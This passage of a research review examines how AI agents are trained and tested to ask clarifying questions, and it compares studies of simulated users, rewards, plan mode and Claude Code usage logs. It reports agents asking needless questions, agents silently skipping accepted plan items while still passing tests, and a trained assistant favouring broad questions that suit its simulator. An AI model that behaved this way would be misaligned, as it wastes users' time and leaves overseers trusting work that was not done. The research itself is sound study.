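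Other differences make asking look more useful than it would be in practice. Simulated users reply at once, understand technical terms and never get annoyed. Pu and colleagues told the agent that its user was a busy executive, but the simulated user answered as promptly as before. Ignoring the burden of interruptions also affects what counts as a bad question. Pu and colleagues' AI judge marked agents down for putting several questions into one message, and found fault with GPT-5.2's questions in 97% of the runs in which it asked any, mostly for this reason. But a person who has to stop work to answer may well prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions.

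Simulated users make mistakes, though not the ones people make. Li and colleagues had the same AI model play the client and, in a separate role, check every reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, of which about 300 (roughly 7% of all replies) were factually wrong. Revision corrected most of the wrong replies. Without a checker, an agent may therefore be marked down on a benchmark for following a wrong answer. A human client's mistakes are harder to screen out, because if the client misremembers a price limit, there is no complete specification to check it against.

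For these reasons, the gains from asking are best treated as estimates of what the missing fact is worth when it arrives promptly and correctly, which is close to the perfect answer in the value-of-information formula. The gain from questioning a real person could be much smaller, or larger if the reply brings up something nobody had thought to put on the list. Li and colleagues could check this by comparing the simulated client's replies with their private records of what the Upwork clients actually wrote.

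## Training agents to ask useful questions

A simulated user given the user's full intent is useful for training agents as well as testing them, because a program can measure what each question achieved. Researchers have used these measurements to reward agents for asking good questions, which ordinary training rarely does.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. The score may come from human raters, an AI model that imitates them, or an automatic test, such as whether a program runs. It usually covers a single response, so a clarifying question, which contains no finished work, scores badly even if it would greatly improve the next response.

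*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One response is complete code that also removes common words, which the user had not requested. The other asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the code. An automatic test gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. But if a guess is right three times in ten, guessing averages 0.3 over many attempts while asking still averages 0, so training favours guessing.

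In a document-editing experiment by Wu and colleagues, models trained on scores for their immediate responses produced worse documents than models trained on scores that took later turns into account. This is better evidence that scoring discourages questions than the fact that models rarely ask them, since models may also fail to notice a gap.

Scoring the whole conversation creates a different problem. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at one task and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a turn that asks for a missing date then gets as much credit as one that repeats a failed search.

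### Counting later turns

Researchers have tried to judge questions by their results since at least 2024, when STaR-GATE selected questions that made a good personalised answer more likely. Pranav M R and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhang, Knox and Choi that simulates several users, each with a different interpretation of the same ambiguous question. Training then favours the clarifying question that best helps the model answer all the simulated users.

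CollabLLM extended this idea to every response in a conversation. For each possible response, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The response's reward is the average score of those simulated conversations, and each score has three parts:

conversation score = task result − length penalty + interactivity

The length penalty rises with the amount of text, to a maximum of 1, and an AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1. In the text-file example, this reward strongly favoured the question once the simulation ran for two or three turns.

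Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the original model prompted to ask questions. They report that training improved task performance by an average of 18.5%, but this is relative to low starting scores. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the pass rate for code rose from 11% to 13%.

The trained model also asked more needless questions. When tested on questions about short passages, the version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The reward for interactivity may have contributed, since a judge can find a conversation engaging even if the model's question was unnecessary.

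### Rewarding the details a question recovers

Later methods measure more directly what a question achieves. Pranav M R and colleagues train an assistant to write descriptions for an image generator, in five steps:

1. An AI model divides a detailed description of a photograph into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check. One description of a road sign has 22.
2. The system hides between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and another model rewrites the rest as a natural request. The road sign request lacks eight details, including the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky.
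3. The assistant sees only the request. It can ask one question for each hidden detail, and a simulated user with the full description answers only what it asks.
4. The assistant writes a complete description, and an AI judge runs the checks. The reward is the share of hidden details that the description includes. Six out of eight would earn 0.75.
5. The system holds 32 conversations about each request and subtracts their average reward. If the average is 0.50, the conversation that earned 0.75 gets +0.25, and one that recovered only two details gets −0.25. Training makes everything the assistant wrote in the first conversation a little more likely, and everything it wrote in the second a little less likely.

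Subtracting the average means the assistant gains little from details it could guess in every conversation. The remainder is roughly the value of information from its questions, added up over the conversation.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others, with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the simulated user and judge. The untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. Both asked about 8.6 questions per request. When they couldn't ask any, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. The researchers compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so the result doesn't show whether this reward is better than CollabLLM's.

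### Comparing a question with carrying on

A detail can be missing without affecting the result. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller, but only asking about the latest arrival time would help the agent choose. Some training methods, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), reward a question for how much its answer reveals about the user's goal, so they can favour questions like the one about the airline.

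CLEAT instead measures whether the agent does better by asking than by carrying on. Both options start from the same point in the same conversation, with the same hidden goal:

value of a question = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

The result is the task score minus any penalty for questions. An agent that continues without asking may still ask something later, so a question gets no credit for information the agent would have obtained anyway.

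Suppose ten people each want a calendar widget. Six describe it fully, and four don't say which of two kinds they want. An agent gets a reward of 1 for the right widget and 0 for the wrong one. If it guesses between the two kinds, it is right half the time, and if it asks, the user always answers correctly. The table shows the average reward per request for three agents at different penalties per question.

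| Agent | Questions asked | No charge | Charge of 0.1 | Charge of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always asks | 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Asks only about the four vague requests | 4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per question, asking about a vague request is worth (1 − 0.1) − 0.5 = 0.4, and asking about a complete one is worth (1 − 0.1) − 1 = −0.1. Without the penalty, asking about a complete request is worth 0, so an agent that always asks does as well as one that asks only when the request is vague. CLEAT sets the penalty to zero unless a benchmark specifies one. A limit on the number of turns still discourages some unnecessary questions, since a question may leave too few turns to finish the job.

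During training, a fixed program or model lists up to six facts that might be missing, such as a date or a budget. The agent usually runs the task five times from each chosen point, twice without asking a question, twice asking about the most promising fact, and once asking about a different fact. A small separate model, called the controller, learns from these comparisons to predict the value of each question. Training also adjusts the agent's own parameters to favour runs that did better than continuing without a question. Weighting stops the questions tried most often from having too much influence. The system then collects new comparisons, because a question loses value if the agent learns to manage without the answer and gains value if the agent learns to use the answer better. After training, the controller asks a question only if its predicted value is above zero.

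The agent was Qwen3-4B, and a larger Qwen model played the user and judged the results. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, though some leads were tiny. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. On telecom support it led by less than one point. The next table covers two benchmarks that test clarification directly. IN3 mixes vague and complete instructions, and AskMind removes necessary information from questions.

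| Measure | Untrained | Imitating demonstrations | GRPO | CollabLLM's method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN3: correct decision to ask or proceed | 65.7% | 77.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 84.0% |
| IN3: missing details recovered, by importance | 54.3% | 63.2% | 53.7% | 56.4% | 67.6% |
| AskMind: correct answers | 38.7% | 43.9% | 39.7% | 44.8% | 48.4% |
| AskMind: all missing information obtained | 24.2% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 25.9% | 34.9% |

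GRPO barely changed when the agent chose to ask questions, which fits the idea that sharing credit across a conversation hides the effect of each question. The comparison with CollabLLM is less conclusive because Huang and colleagues adapted that method to a fixed set of simulated conversations.

CLEAT asked about 85.6% of IN3's vague instructions, and its decisions about whether to ask were correct for 83.95% of all instructions. The overall figure is lower, so the agent must have done worse on the complete instructions, but how much worse depends on what share of the instructions were vague. If seven in eight were vague, CLEAT would have been right on only about 72% of the complete ones, and an agent that always asked would have had a higher overall accuracy, 87.5%. The paper reports how often the agent asked but not how many questions it asked per task, so readers can't tell how much of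 the user's time the gains required.

### What matters in software, and what users can answer

Running a task several times to measure how useful one question is requires a lot of computation in software, where a single attempt may take 30 steps. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) avoid this by first studying which missing information determines whether a task succeeds and which questions users can answer. They then build a reward from the findings.

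The researchers sorted the gaps in 112 badly specified software problems into six categories, then used an AI model to remove some of these categories of information from 500 well-known problems. Across 700 of the reduced versions, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers compared the categories using Shapley values, which measure the average change in predicted success when one category of information is added to different combinations of the others. Descriptions of the error had the highest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the solution (0.098). The program's expected behaviour had a value of 0.057. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

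Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people omit most often is not the information that matters most, but their paper gives conflicting figures. In the text, 65% of the badly specified problems lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, while the table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, people most often omit error information, which is also what matters most, and much of the argument fails. The Shapley values come from a separate experiment, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

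The researchers count a question as answerable if the answer appears in the original problem report but not in the reduced one. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as "Share the stack trace" (the list of steps a program was carrying out when it failed). Unanswerable ones were often about how the program worked internally. Longer lists of questions contained a smaller share of answerable ones and didn't reliably improve success.

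The reward for a list of questions is the average of four scores:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

The first three scores are the shares of questions that ask for information not already in the request, that aren't repetitive or generic, and that the original report answers. Relevance is the average importance of the categories the questions concern. A list that does too badly on one score gets nothing for the later ones, so the model can't earn credit for answerable questions whose answers it already has. Because every score is a share or an average, a second good question adds nothing to the reward, which probably helps explain why the trained model asks so few.

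That model, CLARITI, is a version of Qwen3-8B that only writes questions. It was trained on 3,000 examples and then, using the reward, on 1,000 further problems. In the test, it asked all its questions at once, GPT-5 answered them from the original report, and a different model wrote the code. The table gives results on 250 problems.

| Source of questions | Questions per problem | Answerability score | Problems solved |
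|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 0.339 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 0.369 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 0.373 | 36.8% |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 2.5 | 0.341 | 24.4% |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 2.2 | 0.390 | 32.0% |
| None, but with the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI's main advantage over GPT-5 was that it asked 41% fewer questions, since it solved only three more problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say CLARITI reached 88% of the success possible with the full report, but an agent that asked no questions would reach 54%. CLARITI closed 75% of the gap between asking no questions and having the full report, and GPT-5 closed 69%.

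In one problem, a program put unwanted spaces into PDF files. CLARITI asked for screenshots, an example and version numbers. GPT-5 asked the user to distinguish between two ways the typesetting software creates a space, which few people reporting the fault would know how to do. Still, CLARITI's answerability score of 0.373 means that most of its questions got no useful answer either.

Removing the answerability score from training cut success almost to the level of asking no questions. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the information the coding agent receives. Their figures make this doubtful, because GPT-5 Nano asked twice as many questions, which were just as unanswerable, yet its agent solved 29.6% of the problems. Some other change in the questions, or chance, must explain part of the drop.

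### Questions that suit the simulator

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, including habits that work better with a simulated user than with a real one. Pranav M R and colleagues instructed their assistant to ask about one detail at a time, but it had a fixed number of questions, so it did better when one question drew out two details. In an audit of 667 answers to the trained assistant, 31% revealed two or more hidden details. For 81% of the revealed details, the assistant had asked only about the topic, such as the sign, without naming the property.

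The researchers don't regard this as exploiting the simulator, because the simulated user almost never volunteered a detail on an unrelated subject. That seems fair, but the training did favour broad questions, which leave more of the work to the person answering. In a later trial with people, the trained assistant asked questions like "What elements should be included in the scene", while the untrained one asked "What color are the lanterns?"

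CLARITI's reward, like the scoring in *HiL-Bench*, penalises questions whose answers are not recorded. Training therefore discourages the agent from asking, for example, when a fault first appeared if the user left that out of the original report.

Real users also give incomplete replies. Bao and colleagues imitated this by replacing about 40% of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies with a note that they were inaudible. The customer didn't know anything had been lost. An agent trained with clear replies completed 53.9% of shop-service tasks when the replies were clear and 41.2% when sentences were missing. Training with incomplete replies did not help. Agents trained that way completed about 40% of the tasks under the same conditions.

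Asking more questions did not help either. On a set of booking tasks, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask five times as often after a lost sentence, but success changed by no more than two points. One request at the right moment recovered far more than a request after every lost sentence. The agent seemed unable to keep track of what it knew, and it listed as missing about half of the details it had received.

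Bao and colleagues got better results by making the agent write down, before each action, what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. Their training compares turns from different attempts that have reached the same situation, which credits a useful question separately. A small model trained this way completed 76.8% of the booking tasks with incomplete replies, compared with 72.0% under ordinary GRPO.

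### Needless questions and new tasks

An agent has to learn when to ask as well as what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards the two skills separately. The reward for what to ask measures how much more likely the correct answer becomes after the user's reply, and the reward for when to ask depends on whether the request was ambiguous.

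During training, the image assistant always asked a fixed number of questions, so it had no practice in deciding when to stop. When the researchers let it decide, it stopped too early, and its recovery of hidden details fell by 7 to 13 points across their tests. They also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any moment, expecting it to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

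Some evidence suggests that agents trained to ask questions carry the skill over to new tasks. CLEAT had the highest scores on two conversational games it had not trained on, although both came from the same collection as two of its training tasks. CLARITI was trained and tested on different software projects, but always on software faults. Its ranking of categories would have to be redone for other kinds of work, since a request for a mobility device, for example, has no error message. CollabLLM was tested on the tasks least like its training task, and its needless questions nearly tripled.

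### Trials with people

CLEAT and CLARITI have been tested only with simulated users. Trials of CollabLLM and the image assistant involved people, and both found that training helped.

In the CollabLLM trial, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and CollabLLM users finished 10.4% sooner. They also finished 15.6% sooner than people whose assistant had only a prompt telling it to ask questions. One person in the prompt-only group complained of hearing "the same questions over and over", though a CollabLLM user also had to repeat information. The participants began with only a rough idea of what they wanted to write, so this trial is closer than most to working with a client whose intent is unsettled.

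Pranav M R and colleagues registered their trial's design in advance. They analysed 456 rounds by 76 people, who each used both the trained and the untrained assistant. In each round, participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They could earn a bonus for close matches. The similarity scores in the table measure how much the conversation improved on the participant's first request, as judged by an AI model that compares the resulting image with the photograph.

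| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions but read and wrote more words, and they still finished sooner with closer matches. The broad questions therefore worked with both real people and the simulator. The researchers did not measure whether the questions felt like less effort.

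The trial tested what to ask but not when to ask it, because both assistants had to ask a question at every turn until the participant stopped. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so they could say what belonged in the background. A client who has not yet imagined the result may find that question especially hard to answer.

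## Tests of better written instructions

People can also write better instructions, so that the agent has less to ask about. Researchers have tested several ways to do this: adding requirements, labelling guesses, helping clients describe what they want, and having somebody approve a plan before work begins.

### Which requirements to write down

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing prompts that developers write for products such as a travel adviser. A model applies these prompts to every request, much as a coding agent applies a file of house rules. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, then checked the models' answers against all 20.

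Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, but in 41.1% of cases the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. It could guess formatting requirements, such as a summary at the top, in 70.7% of cases, but requirements that apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather, in only 22.9%. Models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told, so developers seem to have trouble telling which requirements a model can guess.

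These defaults are unstable. Success on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as success on a stated one. When a newer version of the model replaced an older one, success fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. A developer can rely less on a model's defaults than a client can on a longtime designer's habits, because the supplier may change the model.

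Stating every requirement causes a different problem, because models miss more of them when the list is long. When the prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted, but in many cases the model seemed to just miss some of a long list.

Listing many requirements makes models less likely to meet each one, but it probably still gets more of them met in total, so Yang and colleagues go too far in calling it an "anti-pattern" to list every requirement. Models can hardly meet stated requirements more than 98.7% of the time, so the 22.6-point gap implies that they met unstated ones about 76% of the time at most. Both models did better than that with 19 requirements listed.

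Their alternative is to state only what the model would otherwise miss. A search program includes or omits each requirement, tries nine prompts, and keeps the one whose answers meet the most requirements, stated or not. On Llama 3.3, this raised the average score from 79.7% to 83.5% and cut the prompts to just over half their length. Most of the improvement came from product descriptions, which gained 8.7 points, while travel advice gained less than one. Another method, which used the same feedback to reword and reorganise the prompt, reached 85.5%.

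The shorter prompt relies on the model to meet unstated requirements, which the researchers found were the most likely to fail after an update. Yang and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep the full list and check every item whenever the model changes. That makes sense for a product with many users, but not for somebody who wants one calendar. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long lists.

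### Marking what is a guess

When a brief leaves out a detail, the agent can at least show that it guessed. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested this on 50 engineering briefs. The agent had to turn each brief into an exact specification for a topology-optimisation program, which works out where to put a limited amount of material so that a part is as stiff as possible under a given load. Forty briefs were complete, seven lacked a fact that would change the design, and three described impossible problems that the agent should refuse.

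One incomplete brief, for a camera mount, gives the dimensions, the aluminium alloy, the face that bolts to the frame and a load of 80 newtons, but its only guidance on weight is to make the mount "as light as practical". The program requires a figure for the fraction of the available space to fill, and the researchers' recorded answer was 15%.

In two of the conditions, the agent had to tag every item in its specification as stated, derived or assumed. The camera mount's load is stated because the brief gives it, while the fraction to fill is assumed because the agent has to choose it. Another brief calls for a torque of 40 newton-metres, applied through two lugs whose centres are 64 millimetres apart. The load of 625 newtons on each lug is derived, because the agent can calculate it from those figures.

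The table gives the results for GPT-6.1-Sol. Right outcomes include correct refusals.

| Instruction to the agent | Right outcomes out of 50 | Wrong specifications delivered as finished | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and say so | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Ask | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Guess and tag every item | 42 | 8 | 0 |
| Tag every item, ask only about assumed ones | 47 | 3 | 6 |

An agent that was only required to state its guesses gave the engineer little help, because all 47 of its finished specifications came with a message that mentioned an assumption, including the 41 that were right.

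Tags were more precise, but they did not make the specifications more accurate. The drop from 44 to 42 is no larger than the difference between two runs of the guessing condition. In all eight wrong specifications, the agent had tagged a wrong item as assumed. However, 25 of the 39 correct specifications also contained an assumed item, not counting material properties. An engineer who reviewed every specification with such a tag would check 33 to find eight errors. That 24% error rate is not much higher than the 17% for all specifications, so the tags are a weak guide to which specifications are wrong. They may be better at showing an engineer where to look within a specification, but Yang and Wang did not test this with engineers.

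Asking questions freely gave a perfect score, but 45 of the 59 questions were about briefs that were already complete. Compared with guessing, asking corrected five errors on incomplete briefs and only one on a complete brief. The answers came from a script with access to the correct facts, not from an engineer.

When tags were combined with questions, the agent no longer asked anything about complete briefs. Three errors remained, and in each case the agent had tagged the item it got wrong as assumed but had not asked about it. For the camera mount, it asked nothing and used at least a third more material than the recorded answer. The first six questions and the other 53 each account for three right outcomes, although differences this small could be due to chance. Yang and Wang suggest requiring the agent to settle every assumed item that would change the design, but they have not tested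 this.

Tags made less difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which asked few questions anyway. It got 46 outcomes right and asked seven questions when it could ask freely, compared with 47 right and five questions when it used tags. One of its errors was a stiffness value in the wrong units, which it had tagged "stated". An engineer who checked only the items tagged "assumed" would have missed it.

The researchers wrote the briefs and judged the disputed answers themselves. When they judged separately, they agreed on 33 of 41. As in the tests of research agents, the scoring also gave no credit for a wrong assumption that a reader could have corrected immediately.

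### Helping the client write

Paludan and colleagues used their interviews with 11 designers to build a tool that questions clients before the first meeting. They tested it on 50 people who played clients with imaginary projects. Each person used one of four versions, which differed in whether they included a conversational AI and whether people typed their answers or chose from options.

Both the AI and the options gave designers clearer answers from clients. But both also lowered the tool's score for dependability, which reflects how predictable and controllable it feels, and clients found the versions with AI less efficient.

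A clear answer may still be wrong, as when somebody picks "playful" from a list in which no option fits. People inventing a project for a test may also have no settled wishes for an answer to match. The researchers assessed the answers, not designs based on them. Seven of the ten design companies from the interviews later commented on the tool and thought an AI assistant could be useful if it adapted to both sides and respected the designer's expertise.

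Earlier work focused on the designer. In an experiment described by Paludan and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues asked senior digital product designers to draft briefs with ChatGPT. The designers finished significantly faster and had a better experience. Zhu and colleagues had found that designers struggle with unfamiliar subjects and complicated groups of stakeholders. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar industry, but somebody has to tell it what two departments of the client's company disagree about.

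### Approving a plan before the work starts

An agent can also write the detailed version for the person to approve. In plan mode, a feature of Claude Code, Codex and similar tools, the agent studies the project and proposes changes, but makes them only after the user accepts the plan.

People often approve an agent's plan without reading it closely. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

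Felder and colleagues then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that shows the plan's assumptions, decisions and final checks as separate items, which the user can comment on or reject. It labels each assumption with its source, rather like Yang and Wang's tags. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, one with Waypoint and one with ordinary plan mode. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help.

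| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' requests about the software's behaviour or testing | 13 | 35 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

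Ten more minutes of review were therefore associated with about 1.25 more of each developer's own requests appearing in the finished software. The review may not explain the whole increase, because Waypoint separately instructs the agent to run each check and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode concerned testing, final checks or working in small steps.

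Felder and colleagues also had agents build the features 16 times with no plan. All 48 results, planned or not, passed every test of the original requirements. Those requirements were already clear, so a plan could not improve the test results. Plans helped because developers thought of new requirements when they saw a proposal, such as keeping deleted bookmarks for 30 days and showing how many days remained. This fits Rittel and Webber's argument that people discover some of what they need only by considering a solution.

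Agents do not always follow a good plan. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers audit the specification instead of every line of generated code. A reviewer who did only that in this experiment would have missed nine accepted requests, out of 51, that agents did not carry out. One program passed all the tests even though the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile screens.

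Developers were more willing to let an agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a quiz about the plan and the code. Their confidence may have grown more than their understanding, although a three-question quiz with 16 people could easily miss a real improvement.

When an agent asks questions before proposing a plan, the questions may matter more than the plan. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people make spreadsheets for tasks such as a household budget, once with a plan mode and once without. In plan mode, the agent asked questions and then proposed a short plan. People stated an average of 4.1 requirements when answering the questions but 0.7 after seeing the plan, and 14 of the 24 accepted the first plan unchanged.

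Planning led people to state their requirements earlier, but not to state more of them. They averaged 6.5 new requirements with planning and 6.4 without. The finished spreadsheets had similar features, and people were about equally satisfied with them. Planning took slightly longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8) but used about a third fewer tokens, because people asked for fewer corrections. Most participants preferred planning. Kumar and colleagues work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.

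Planning does not seem to help agents with an incomplete request when nobody answers questions or reviews the plan. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* compares agents that planned first with agents that started work immediately. With planning, the success rate stayed at 3.1% for GPT-5.6-Luna and fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan for part of the task, and carried out only that part.

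### What a longer brief costs

In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) measured how much a detailed specification saves in computing costs. Kimi K3 made 2,700 attempts at five software repairs, using specifications of different lengths. Cutting a full specification down to only a user story, a short account of who wants the change and why, raised the cost of a run by 29.7% but had no measurable effect on whether the repair worked. However, agents completed four of the five repairs at least 98% of the time, which left little room for a better specification to improve the success rate.

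A full specification also saved little money. Runs cost about 12 cents on average at the lowest reasoning effort and 56 cents at the highest, so the saving was roughly 3 to 17 cents. An engineer paid $60 an hour earns 17 cents in ten seconds. On repairs this small, the saving on computing alone does not justify writing a longer specification.

Most individual sections made little difference, except the acceptance scenarios, which describe particular cases the software must handle. One for a calendar might read, "Given a 31-day month that begins on a Saturday, when the user opens it, then all the dates appear." Removing these scenarios made agents take 7% more steps, while removing general statements of success had no measurable effect. Pasting in the raw output of a failed test, which takes a few seconds, was the cheapest option for four of the five repairs at low effort.

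Detailed instructions matter more when the work is harder. *CodeSpec* (2026) reports that agents building larger software features passed 70.7% of tests with specifications that a program could check automatically and 62.6% without them. *The Specification Gap* (2026) reports that test results on 51 programming tasks worsened steadily as the specification lost detail. Even with the most detailed specification, agents that each wrote part of a program passed only 58.2% of tests, compared with 88.6% for one agent that wrote the whole program.

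Writing instructions also takes time. Yang and Wang used a standard model of typing and mouse movements to estimate how long an expert would need to set up one of their engineering problems. They estimated 104 seconds to enter the problem directly into the program's interface, 141 seconds to type a brief for the agent, and 25 seconds to paste in an existing brief. These estimates leave out the time an engineer needs to check the agent's specification, so even pasting a brief may save less time than they suggest.

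Software teams report a similar trade-off. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for writing specifications. The practitioners described more reliable agents but more planning and reviewing, and they used specifications mainly for new features. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found that projects with better specifications tended to have less complex code. The correlation was weak (−0.206), and it may exist because careful teams write both better specifications and simpler code.

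Agents can now write long specifications in minutes, which moves much of the burden from the writer to the reader. One practitioner in the EPIC study said that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created". To reduce this burden, Waypoint folds away the details that only the agent needs, so the developer sees the scope, assumptions, decisions and checks first. Across both versions of plan mode in that experiment, seven of the 32 planning sessions still ended without any comment or request about the plan.

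## Records of real use: agents working for real people and from real briefs

The developers who planned features for a bookmark manager did not need those features themselves. People who use an agent for their own work have more reason to object when it does the wrong thing. Logs of coding agents show how often people correct the agents and how often the agents ask questions, but not whether a question an agent never asked would have helped. Benchmarks made from professional jobs include a brief and a finished piece of work, but no client the agent can talk to.

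### How often Claude Code asks

The companies that sell agents have the largest records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 interactive sessions, it compares how often Claude asks a question with how often the user interrupts. It counts both by turn, which starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Claude classified the difficulty of the tasks and the reasons for stopping, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

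Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and both happened more on harder tasks. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that complex tasks involve more decisions per turn, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more. Anthropic also acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

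People interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. They also more often let it act without approving each step, in roughly 20% of sessions for people with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users seem to have stopped checking every action and started stepping in when something went wrong, though they may also have been attempting harder work. Anthropic's report has no graph of the agent's questions by user experience.

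| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | Why people interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
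| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about an unclear request. A choice between approaches may also depend on what the user prefers, so counting those stops too, as many as 48% could have concerned the user's intent. Another third were to get test results or access, which even a careful brief might not include.

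Most interruptions were not about missing information either. If new and experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, people interrupted to supply context or corrections in about 2% to 3% of turns. Few interrupted to change the requirements, but this table does not count people who changed their minds after seeing the finished work, because they send a new message instead of interrupting.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check these figures against the sessions. The company also has a stake in them, because it cites them to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action an agent takes.

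### What people correct

Independent researchers have to rely on developers who publish their logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions collected through Entire.io, a tool that records work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. Anthropic found the reverse, with the agent asking more often than people interrupted.

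The two groups of users differ, since those in SWE-chat are open-source developers who adopted a new tool early, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. The definitions probably differ too. Baumann and colleagues seem to count only the agent's use of a special question tool, which would leave out questions asked at the end of an ordinary reply. Either way, the rate is low. If questions were spread evenly, asking in 3% of turns would produce at least one question in about 14% of five-turn sessions (1 − 0.97⁵). By comparison, Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 23% to 79% of its test sessions, though the prompts there encouraged it to ask.

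People corrected the agent after it had finished a turn far more often than they interrupted it. In about 46% of their prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The rate reached 74% in two groups of prompts, one of them about the visible parts of software. That fits the idea that people recognise what they want when they see it, but a misplaced button is also easier to spot than a fault in hidden code.

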